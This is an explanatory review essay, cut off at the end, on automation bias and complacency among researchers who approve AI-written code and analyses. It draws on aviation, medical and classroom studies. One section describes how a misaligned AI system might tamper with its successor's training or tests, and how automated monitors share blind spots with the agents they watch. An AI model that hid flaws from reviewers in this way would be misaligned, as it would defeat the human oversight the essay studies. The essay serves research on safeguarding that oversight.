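# Automation bias and deference among expert researchers who rely on AI output

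## The question and the terms it uses

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag a problem, in place of evidence that one already has or could easily get. Researchers first studied it mainly in aviation, where pilots sometimes obeyed a false cockpit alert, and later in medicine and other fields. It now matters in research because AI systems write code, run experiments and draft conclusions that a human researcher then approves. It is unclear whether skilled researchers resist the bias. One might expect them to, especially the staff of AI developers, who know how the systems work.

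### An example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change to a model's training data improved its answers to science questions. She gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person approving each one. Twenty minutes later she has a script that runs without errors, a plot and a short summary. The plot shows the model scoring four points higher with the new data, about what she had hoped for. She can put the result in tomorrow's presentation now, or she can check it first, which could take the rest of the afternoon.

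Suppose the agent's summary recommends leaving out three training runs because they crashed, but the logs in her folder show that they finished normally and scored badly. If she leaves them out, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong machine advice. Suppose instead that some of the test questions also appear in the new training data, so part of the gain is memorisation. If the agent gives no warning and she never thinks to look, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are hard to guard against because she has no false statement to compare with the logs and must think of the problem unprompted.

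Verification means any step that could show that an output is wrong. The researcher could open the logs, recompute one bar of the plot by hand, or run the script on made-up data with a known answer. Running the same script again hardly counts, because the faulty filter would drop the same three runs. Glancing at the plot counts only if the likely errors would make it look odd, but in this case they make it look good.

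Scientists are often in her position. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, point out that people who program for science often explore data or simulate systems that nobody can observe directly, so they do not know beforehand what a correct result looks like. In the researchers' accounts of AI use that they collected, the check mentioned most often was simply running the code.

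*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the example. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python worked through short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed every check on the screen but broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Most of them called themselves intermediate programmers and none was working on a project of their own, so a specialist might well do better on familiar work. Still, the experiment shows that people can miss a defect and feel confident in the code even after being warned that the checks are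 limited.

### Reliance, deference and expertise

Over-reliance is accepting output that one should reject, and under-reliance is rejecting output that one should accept. Our researcher over-relies if she presents the faulty plot, and under-relies if she throws away a sound analysis and spends two days redoing it by hand. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, often call these misuse and disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that audit software, notes in its summary of that research that false alarms often cause disuse.

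Deference is a broader term than automation bias, and it implies no blame. It means adopting a machine's answer because the machine gave it, whether or not that is justified. Nearly everyone defers to a pocket calculator and is right to. The ideal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability on the task at hand. Trust should depend on the task because an agent may be excellent at writing plotting code and poor at deciding which runs to exclude. A researcher who has watched it write plotting code a hundred times has learned little about how well it chooses exclusions.

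Complacency is checking a machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A complacent person may avoid any consequences for years, while a careful person can still accept a wrong result. Suppose the flaw in the analysis was in a purchased dataset that the researcher could not inspect. She would have over-relied by accepting a false result, but she would not have shown automation bias, because she overlooked no evidence that she could easily have checked. An experiment that only counts accepted errors cannot distinguish this kind of over-reliance from automation bias. It also has to record what other evidence the person could have checked.

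Expertise here means skill at the task itself, which is distinct from years in the job and familiarity with AI. When Dissanayake and colleagues grouped their participants by self-rated Python skill, beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is thin evidence, since there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but it is a reason to distinguish knowledge of AI from the ability to recognize faulty code. Expert reviewers can also become less expert through deskilling, the gradual loss of an ability from lack of practice once a machine does the work.

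### Why it matters at an AI developer

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. The example above describes ordinary work at Anthropic. The human part of such work is increasingly code review (reading a proposed change to shared code) and merging (adding the change to the code in use). If AI systems come to do most of the research and people approve it, how well they review it may be the main safeguard against a bad change reaching the next model.

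Some bad changes are mistakes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, observe that a flaw that passes from research code into a trained model is expensive to remove, because the developer has to retrain the model, and that it may never be found. Other bad changes could come from a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe how such a system might tamper with its successor's training, or with the tests the successor must pass, so that the next model inherits the fault and nobody notices.

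In addition to human reading, developers run automated monitors, AI systems that scan the agents' activity and flag suspicious parts for a person to examine. These monitors have gaps in coverage and may share blind spots with the agents they watch, so Pistillo and colleagues call the human reviewers the last line of defence. They add that no developer has published a test of how many deliberately planted flaws these reviewers catch.

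A second check is useful to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. If a reviewer adopts an agent's conclusion because the agent reached it, she will be right exactly when the agent is, and the company will have one check where its procedures list two. In this sense, a human check can lack independence even when the reviewer is competent.

### The argument in four premises

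The worry about research staff comes to this:

1. People who supervise a usually correct machine check it less and accept some of its errors.
2. Expertise does not reliably prevent this.
3. The checks that people do make miss many errors, and they miss more as the volume of work grows.
4. Researchers, including the staff of AI developers, work in this way.

The conclusion is that such staff would provide little independent check on faulty or misaligned work if AI systems did most of the research.

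Premises 1 and 3 affect the share of errors a reviewer catches in different ways. Let *c* be the share of the agents' output that she examines, and *d* the share of errors in that part that she finds. Premise 1 concerns *c*, and premise 3 mostly concerns *d*. If errors are spread evenly, she catches *c* × *d* of them. To use invented figures, a reviewer who examines half the output and finds 40% of the errors there catches 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all errors, while one who examines 90% and finds 80% catches 72%. Growing volume lowers both *c* and *d*, because the reviewer has more output to cover in the same working day and less time for each piece.

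Errors are probably not spread evenly. A reviewer who knows where agents tend to make mistakes can examine a tenth of the output and catch far more than a tenth of the errors, though a misaligned agent that knows where reviewers look could reduce that share. The argument therefore depends on quantities. Its premises refer to "some" errors and "many" errors and its conclusion to "little" protection, and the conclusion follows only if the numbers are bad enough among the people in question. Findings about pilots or students do not provide those numbers, so premise 4 is needed as a separate premise.

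The four-step form is a reconstruction. The pieces come from several publications that differ a good deal in how far they go.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, is the most cautious. It treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy: people rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Bengio and colleagues say people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system has better judgement than they do. A liking for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. In the experiment they single out, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort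 or when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. Both findings are a concern for AI developers, where a thorough check can take hours and enthusiasm for AI is presumably common. But the experiment tested only data labelling, and the report discusses users in general rather than expert researchers. According to the report, the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Bengio and colleagues also report the argument that weakened judgement could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they class such wider effects as highly speculative.

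Bodkin and colleagues come much closer to the full argument. They think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand given time. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless". According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, reviewers who cannot keep up must either rubber-stamp the work or pass the reviewing to more agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how much AI research is automated, also notes that automated researchers can generate experiments, code and decisions needing review faster than people do.

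*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, disputes an assumption behind many safety plans, that placing a human anywhere in the process turns an automated claim into a verified one. It treats human oversight as one more stage of verification, whose reliability someone has to establish. This claim is weaker than the conclusion above, because the human stage may turn out to work well once someone measures it.

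### The case for deferring

The opposing view is that staff at AI developers are well placed to judge when to defer to an agent. They see more agent failures than almost anyone else, and some of them build the tests that expose those failures, so they can check the places where an agent is likely to cut corners and accept the rest. On this view, deferring to a more accurate source is reasonable. Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 analyses right and a researcher working unaided gets 95. If she overruled the agent whenever they disagreed, she would spend a week on the analyses and still get only 95 right. Checking also takes time that could go to running experiments. Although their participants missed defects, Dissanayake and colleagues accept that checking every action of a capable agent is unnecessary and burdensome, and in interviews they found people who deliberately checked less when little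 was at stake. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias, and research staff do answer to colleagues for what they merge.

Someone who holds this view can accept that people check a reliable machine less and deny that this is a mistake. The disagreement is then about premise 2 and whether staff know the agents' weak points well enough to look in the right places. But the calculation that makes deference sensible for one researcher on one analysis uses the agent's average accuracy and treats its errors as accidents. A developer worried about misalignment cares about the rare case in which the error is deliberate and well hidden, and a good average is almost no help in judging that case. Neither side can easily dismiss the possibility that each researcher is right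 to defer, given everything she knows, while the company as a whole lacks the second opinion it believes it has.

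## Automation bias in cockpits, clinics and classrooms

The evidence for premise 1, that people check a usually correct machine less and accept some of its errors, begins with pilots. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka worked with NASA's Ames Research Center on cockpits in which computers had started to diagnose faults as well as fly the plane. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the bias as the omission and commission errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers still use this definition. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so a pilot shows the bias when she reads the alert and skips the gauges.

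In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka counts it as a commission error when a person follows a directive without checking it against other information or follows it despite having seen contrary information. Researchers needed a separate set of experiments to find out which happens more often.

### The false fire alarm

Mosier and Skitka's team had professional pilots fly a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to a trade press account, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting screen showed a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose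 a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the right rule and broke it. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Asking these pilots whether they had checked would therefore have produced some sincere but false answers.

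According to later scholars, Mosier's work found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. That difference may reflect the pilots' age or the aircraft they trained on as much as their skill.

The fire alarm evidence is limited because every pilot saw the alarm, which left no comparison group. Perhaps pilots would shut down an engine just as readily if a colleague shouted "fire". Aviation Today cites a study by other researchers that compared two groups. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews whose equipment sensed faults automatically.

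### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick built an experiment, published in 1999, around that kind of comparison. Eighty undergraduates each did a much simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 such events required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and assured them that the gauges and the map never were.

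The aid did not announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid gave wrong directives on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one followed none.

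The aid still did more good than harm by a simple count. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100 and unaided students to about 84. Skitka's averages imply that the aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about 6 on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. The aid is therefore worth using if all mistakes are equally serious, but not if a mistake on the 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the others. The case for deferring to a coding agent depends on the same ratio.

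The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events correctly, and they guessed about 81%. They still relied on it too heavily, so correcting people's beliefs about a machine's accuracy may do little to change how they use it. How the students divided the work with the aid seems to have mattered more. Those who agreed that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). However, they answered that question after the task, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their mistakes to themselves.

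### Failing to look

Skitka tested whether people who follow wrong advice overlook the contrary evidence or see it and discount it. She gave 200 other students written dilemmas in which the contrary evidence was impossible to overlook. In one, the flight computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing, and the student must choose which to shut down. Each student answered 18 versions, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the danger of a wrong choice. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

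The averages for the three dilemmas, set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant, were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so students as a group showed no preference for the computer. In the aircraft dilemma, where both sources recommended doing something, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from a failure to look.

In the flying task, putting the contrary evidence in plain view did not prevent the bias. The gauges were right beside the aid's messages, and the students had been reading them since the practice session, but they had no attention to spare because the joystick required it constantly. A researcher's logs are usually further from view than those gauges were. The dilemmas also gave students a printed reliability figure for each source, which people at work seldom have.

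In the car and power plant dilemmas, students tended to act when one source indicated that action was needed and the other indicated that it wasn't. In the power plant, they sided with the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and with the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). The pilots' false alarm also indicated a need for action while the other instruments did not, so some of those shutdowns may have come as much from a wish to act as from trust in the computer.

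### Accountability, a second person and training

The pilot experiments give partial support to the argument that accountability keeps research staff careful. In the 1998 study, imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who reported *feeling* accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported the same association among students and commercial pilots. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, presented accountability as a remedy, but their result also concerned people who perceived themselves as accountable. The two 1996 papers share most of their authors and possibly their participants, so they hardly count as separate confirmations.

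Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments, without either causing the other. The result relevant to policy is that the experimenters found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable. An employer who puts a reviewer's name on each approved change is also imposing accountability, and has to hope that the reviewer will come to feel accountable.

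Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in the version of Skitka's study published in 2000, conclude that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong directives. The study tested 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed the buttons while the "co-pilot" helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives.

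A person who misses 1.85 events out of six misses 31% of them. If a second person independently missed 31% as well, both would miss the same event only 0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10% of the time, and pairs would miss about 0.6 events out of six. The actual pairs missed far more. Both students were watching the same screen with the same aid, and each could leave the watching to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. The multiplication problems presumably distracted the co-pilot too. Two engineers who review the same agent's code with the same summary have some of these problems.

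Explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors more than ordering or reminding them to check the aid. Skitka told one group of students that they *could* check the aid's directives and another that they *must*. She told a third group that they must, and also explained what omission and commission errors are and why people make them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%), compared with 3.84 and 3.31 in the first two groups. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which involve no directive to check.

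### Right answers that turned wrong

People who give a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice might have given the same answer without it, so counting wrong answers does not measure automation bias. To show that the advice caused the errors, researchers can compare people who receive it with a group that gets none, as Skitka did. They can also record each person's answer before giving the advice, or give two groups identical advice and tell them that it comes from different sources.

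Medical researchers have often compared clinicians' answers before and after they see a system's advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, who reviewed studies of clinical decision support in 2012, proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives that review's range as 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. If this is a relative increase, a doctor who would misjudge 20 cases in 100 unaided would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice.

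Rosbach and colleagues then used the method on pathologists, who had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Experts often disagree on this routine task, and a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They assessed 20 images on their own and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with a prediction from a working AI model. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of genetic test.

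In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert moved their answer across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide these 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

That figure is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was on the correct side of the line and could not have misled anyone. The chance that an expert gives in when the advice is wrong must be higher. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI was on the wrong side for 5 of the 20 images and that the 28 experts had judged 80% of those correctly on their own. They would then have had 28 × 5 × 0.8 = 112 opportunities to be misled, and 38 lapses would make a rate of 34%. Skitka's 65% is a share of the wrong directives only, so the two published figures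 do not show that pathologists are nine times as resistant as students.

When the experts sided with the AI, their estimates crossed to the wrong side of the 25% line slightly more often than to the right side. Their estimates still improved on average. Without a time limit, the mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. Both results can hold because an estimate can move closer to the true percentage without crossing the line. A hospital that cares about the genetic test and one that cares about the percentage could reasonably disagree about whether this AI helped.

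For half the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often. They did so in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. Their wrong answers in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues take to mean that haste makes the bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread within both, the difference could easily be chance. They have firmer evidence that people rely on the AI more when hurried. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's number) to 1 (adopting it).

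### The same mark under two labels

None of this shows whether people defer to machines in particular or to advice in general. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, tested this by changing only the stated source of a mark. They showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, and told some that a fellow teacher had given it and others that an AI system had. The mark was too harsh for some and too lenient for others, and teachers were assigned to versions at random. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School, which is part of one researcher's university.

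Goulas and colleagues measured how far the teachers' revised marks were from an objective rating of the work. When the original mark was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger among teachers who thought they were correcting an AI than among those who thought they were correcting a colleague. When the original mark was too lenient, the AI label made no detectable difference.

Laziness alone cannot explain this, because a lenient mark takes as much effort to correct as a harsh one. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers how able and how responsible they thought the source of the mark was. Teachers rated the AI higher on both when it was harsh, and these ratings statistically accounted for more than half of the label's effect. Teachers seem to have taken severity as a sign of competence. The researchers did not assign the ratings at random, though, so this part of the result is less well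 supported than the 22% figure.

The experiment also complicates Skitka's conclusion that people fail to look. Both groups had the same student work and were asked to review the mark. Some participants may have read the work less closely when they believed a capable system had already read it, but it is at least as plausible that they read it and gave their own judgement less weight. This second explanation does not fit Skitka's students, who were choosing between a computer and a gauge and had no judgement of their own to discount.

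Monash Business School also found that teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. AI developers employ many people who fit that description. But being confident with technology is different from having watched a particular system fail many times, which is the experience defenders of research staff have in mind.

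### Anchoring, authority and ordinary error

Several other things can look like automation bias in the data. One is anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate even when the number is irrelevant. Researchers measure it with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI predicts 40%, and she settles on 30%, she has given the AI's prediction a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 560 final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44. They call this moderate anchoring. They also cite research that treats moving about halfway toward independent, well-meant advice as rational, because averaging two people's estimates partly cancels their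 errors. People usually move only about 30% of the way.

That pathologist is hard to classify. If the true figure is 20%, she crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction, which counts as automation bias. But she chose a figure between her own and the machine's, as she might have with a respected colleague's estimate, and doing so over many cases could serve her well. An experimenter could test whether the machine was responsible by showing other experts the same 40%, presented as a colleague's estimate or as a number drawn at random. If the 40% shifted their estimates equally whatever its stated source, the effect would be anchoring.

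The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad. The AI's number had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The contrast probably overstates their discernment, because an expert whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better at a second attempt even without help, and so would move closer to any accurate prediction.

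Obedience to authority is harder to separate from automation bias. Aviation Today lists it among the causes, on the grounds that people treat computers as authority figures and conform to them. A teacher might read the essay, privately think it deserves a 15, and leave the AI's 11 in place because she takes the system to be the school's official marker. She has judged the essay correctly but doesn't believe she may overrule the AI. Asking teachers what mark the work deserves, and separately what mark they would enter, would distinguish this obedience from misplaced trust in the AI's ability. Goulas and colleagues' figure for perceived ability and responsibility combines the two motives, since ability concerns whether the mark is right and responsibility concerns whose job it was to get it right. Evidence of the AI's mistakes might change the mind of a teacher who overrates its ability, but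 the teacher who obeys it already knows the mark is wrong and needs permission to change it.

Some errors would occur even without automation. Skitka's unaided students missed 3% of the critical events, and one can subtract that from the 41%. The pathology experiment has no such baseline. If an expert estimates 23% in the first session and 27% in the second, when the AI predicts 35%, she may have followed the AI, or she may have seen the image a little differently two weeks later, as experts do on this task. Rosbach and colleagues regard the 38 lost right answers as errors unlikely to have occurred without the AI, but some may well reflect this ordinary variation. Estimating how many would require a group that assessed the images twice without help.

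### From short tasks to research

Studies of pilots, students, pathologists and teachers support one half of premise 1, that people accept some of a machine's errors. The comparisons with unaided students and with a human label also show that the machine causes some errors beyond those due to ordinary carelessness. The other half, that people check less, is inferred. Unaided students caught nearly all the events that aided students often missed, so the aided students were presumably watching the gauges less, but Skitka recorded only button presses, not where anyone looked.

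The error rates can't be assumed to hold for research. Skitka's students had about ten seconds to notice a gauge before it returned to normal, and half of the pathologists' estimates had a ten-second limit. A researcher can spend an afternoon checking an output, run a test or ask a colleague. But attention declines over long stretches of monitoring, and these sessions were too short to show much of that decline.

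The experimenters also knew the right answers, and Skitka gave her students gauges that were never wrong. Researchers seldom have a source that reliable, and even a script written to test an agent's analysis can have faults. When researchers accept a false result, they may therefore often be showing over-reliance rather than automation bias in the strict sense.

Finally, each person in these experiments judged one piece of advice at a time, whether a directive, a percentage or a mark. A coding agent presents a series of decisions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. If the researcher from the opening example accepts the agent's claim that three training runs crashed, the plot, the averages and the written summary will all agree, because they all leave out those runs.

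## Complacency and justified trust

Research on complacency has concentrated on the claim that people check a machine less when it is usually correct, which is the half of premise 1 that Skitka could only infer. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter has to know how often people checked and how often they should have. The best-known experiment instead counted the failures that people missed.

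### Forty people in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do three tasks at once in a flight simulation on a desktop computer, over four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand. An automated routine did the third task, monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

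After about 20 minutes of monitoring an automated routine while doing two other tasks, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine's reliability alternated. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

Variation in the routine's reliability seems to have kept people watching it, perhaps because every bad spell reminded them that it could fail. Average reliability doesn't explain the difference between the groups. If people had watched a routine more closely because it was less reliable on average, the alternating group should have performed between the other two, since its routine's average reliability was between theirs.

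Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey later developed these findings into a general account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Consider a researcher who is writing a paper while a coding agent runs her analyses. If she neglects the paper, she notices within the hour because the page stays blank, but usually nothing happens if she neglects the agent's logs. Each uneventful day makes it a little easier to leave the logs closed. Noticing a failure could reverse the habit, but she is less likely to notice one if she isn't reading the logs.

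Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention. A person who misses a fault the system didn't flag and a person who obeys a false alarm may both have been attending to something else. On this account, people can be complacent without being lazy or holding any particular belief about the machine.

Training seems to offer little protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey report it in both novices and experts, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Their account suggests that this is because practising with a reliable machine mostly gives a trained operator more uneventful hours.

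The result for alternating reliability suggests inserting failures on purpose so that people keep checking. The support for this remedy is indirect, because a routine that performs badly for ten minutes out of every twenty fails far more than any employer would deliberately make working software fail. Another possible remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance that reproduces the effects of both varying reliability and intermittently returning control to the operator. For a researcher, the equivalent would be doing every tenth analysis herself. The simulation fits flight tasks, which is only weak evidence that this would work for data analysis, where doing the task by hand takes days and not minutes.

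### How often should anyone look?

A person can miss a failure while checking as often as she should. Suppose a night guard walks past a door every ten minutes, and an intruder stands there for two minutes at a random time. The guard will see the intruder only 20% of the time. If she also has nine other doors to watch, a ten-minute round may be the best she can do, and her 80% miss rate shows only that intruders are rare and quick.

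In 2000, the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the complacency literature on the grounds that an experimenter who counts missed failures cannot call anyone complacent without first working out how often that person should have looked. They also objected to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator, and added that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

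Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation of this kind. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Someone growing complacent should get worse as time passes without incident, so Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that the poor detection had some other cause.

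In their model, the best way to divide attention was the same whatever the automation's reliability, even though one would expect a less reliable machine to need more attention. This result depends on the costs they chose, and someone who chose other costs could judge the same participants differently. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore has no single answer for all settings. Anyone who calls a researcher complacent has to state how much effort a check takes her and how much harm a missed error would do.

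### When a check pays

For a researcher reviewing an agent's output, the standard can be quite simple. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *s* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × s × L > c

Suppose an undetected error in an analysis would waste 40 hours of later work, and a half-hour check finds half of all errors. If 5% of the agent's analyses are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 hour on average, which is twice as long as the check takes. If 2% are wrong, it saves 0.4 hours and isn't worth doing. The check breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

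Over 100 analyses at the 2% error rate, a researcher who checks nothing misses two errors and loses 80 hours to them. If she checks everything, she spends 50 hours checking, finds one of the two errors and loses 40 hours to the other, for a total of 90. She does better by not checking, so she is not complacent if she skips the checks, even though an experimenter who counted detected errors would score her at zero.

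Researchers should therefore check a more accurate agent less, which means that errors in finished work can fall much less than the agent's own error rate. At the 5% rate, the researcher checks everything and 2.5 errors per 100 analyses survive. At the 2% rate, she sensibly stops checking and 2 survive. The agent's error rate has fallen by 60%, but the number of surviving errors has fallen by only a fifth.

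She could also make a shorter check. If a five-minute look at the logs would find 30% of errors, then at the 2% error rate it would save an average of 0.02 × 0.3 × 40 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes. She should therefore skip the half-hour check and make the five-minute one. A researcher who skips both because "the agent is nearly always right" is complacent by this standard, but only for skipping the shorter check.

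Even a good agent needs many checks when an error could cause a very large loss. Suppose an error would pass into a trained model and take the developer the equivalent of 10,000 hours to fix. The half-hour check is then worth doing whenever the error rate is above 0.01%, or one output in 10,000. Few people could honestly claim to know that an agent's error rate is lower than that.

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from an error. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 5% error rate and a 40-hour loss, 30 of those hours fall on colleagues who build on the result. The check then saves the researcher herself 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 hours on average and takes her 0.5. If she considers only her own time, she will skip it, and the company will lose half an hour on average each time. Whether she is complacent depends on whose losses one counts. Telling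 her to be more careful doesn't change this calculation. A company could change it by setting aside time for reviewers to check, or by making the check quicker.

The company could also plant errors. If 2% of an agent's outputs are wrong and the company adds a flaw to another 3%, the reviewer faces an error rate of 5%, and a full check is worth her effort again. This works only if missing a planted flaw is about as bad for her as missing a real one, and only if the planted flaws resemble the real ones. Otherwise she may become good at finding only the planted ones.

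The formula treats *p* as known, but a researcher learns *p* by checking. If she stops checking, she won't notice when an update makes the agent worse or when her own questions move into an area it handles badly. An occasional check of a randomly chosen output therefore has value beyond the errors it catches. A later section covers the empirical question of *s*, how often a check finds an error when there is one.

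### Trust as a substitute for calculation

Hardly anyone works out *p* for each output; people go by trust instead. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much of the later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, and its situations too unpredictable, for anyone to understand it completely. Coding agents meet both conditions, so the argument applies to them.

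Poorly calibrated trust can be too low as well as too high. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, gives the example of a distrustful driver who keeps control of the car even though the automation could have driven more safely and efficiently.

Lee and See distinguish calibration from the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Specificity is how far that trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular situation, rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its plotting code right and 80% of its decisions about which data to exclude. A researcher who thinks it is about 90% reliable at both is right on average, but she underestimates its plotting code and overestimates its decisions about exclusions. With the figures used above, she would spend half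 an hour checking plotting code, where a check saves 0.2 hours, and no more time checking exclusions, where a check saves 4 hours.

Lee and See describe reliance as often a matter of degree, rather than a choice between using the automation and ignoring it. A researcher might accept an agent's plot as it stands, recompute two numbers in its table and choose the exclusions herself. Someone who saw only that she "used the agent's analysis" would not know which parts she had accepted, checked or done herself.

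### When the expert and the machine disagree

Calibrated trust is tested most directly when the machine's answer contradicts the researcher's own. Suppose both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The machine is right 90% of the time and the researcher 80%, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more or less likely.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
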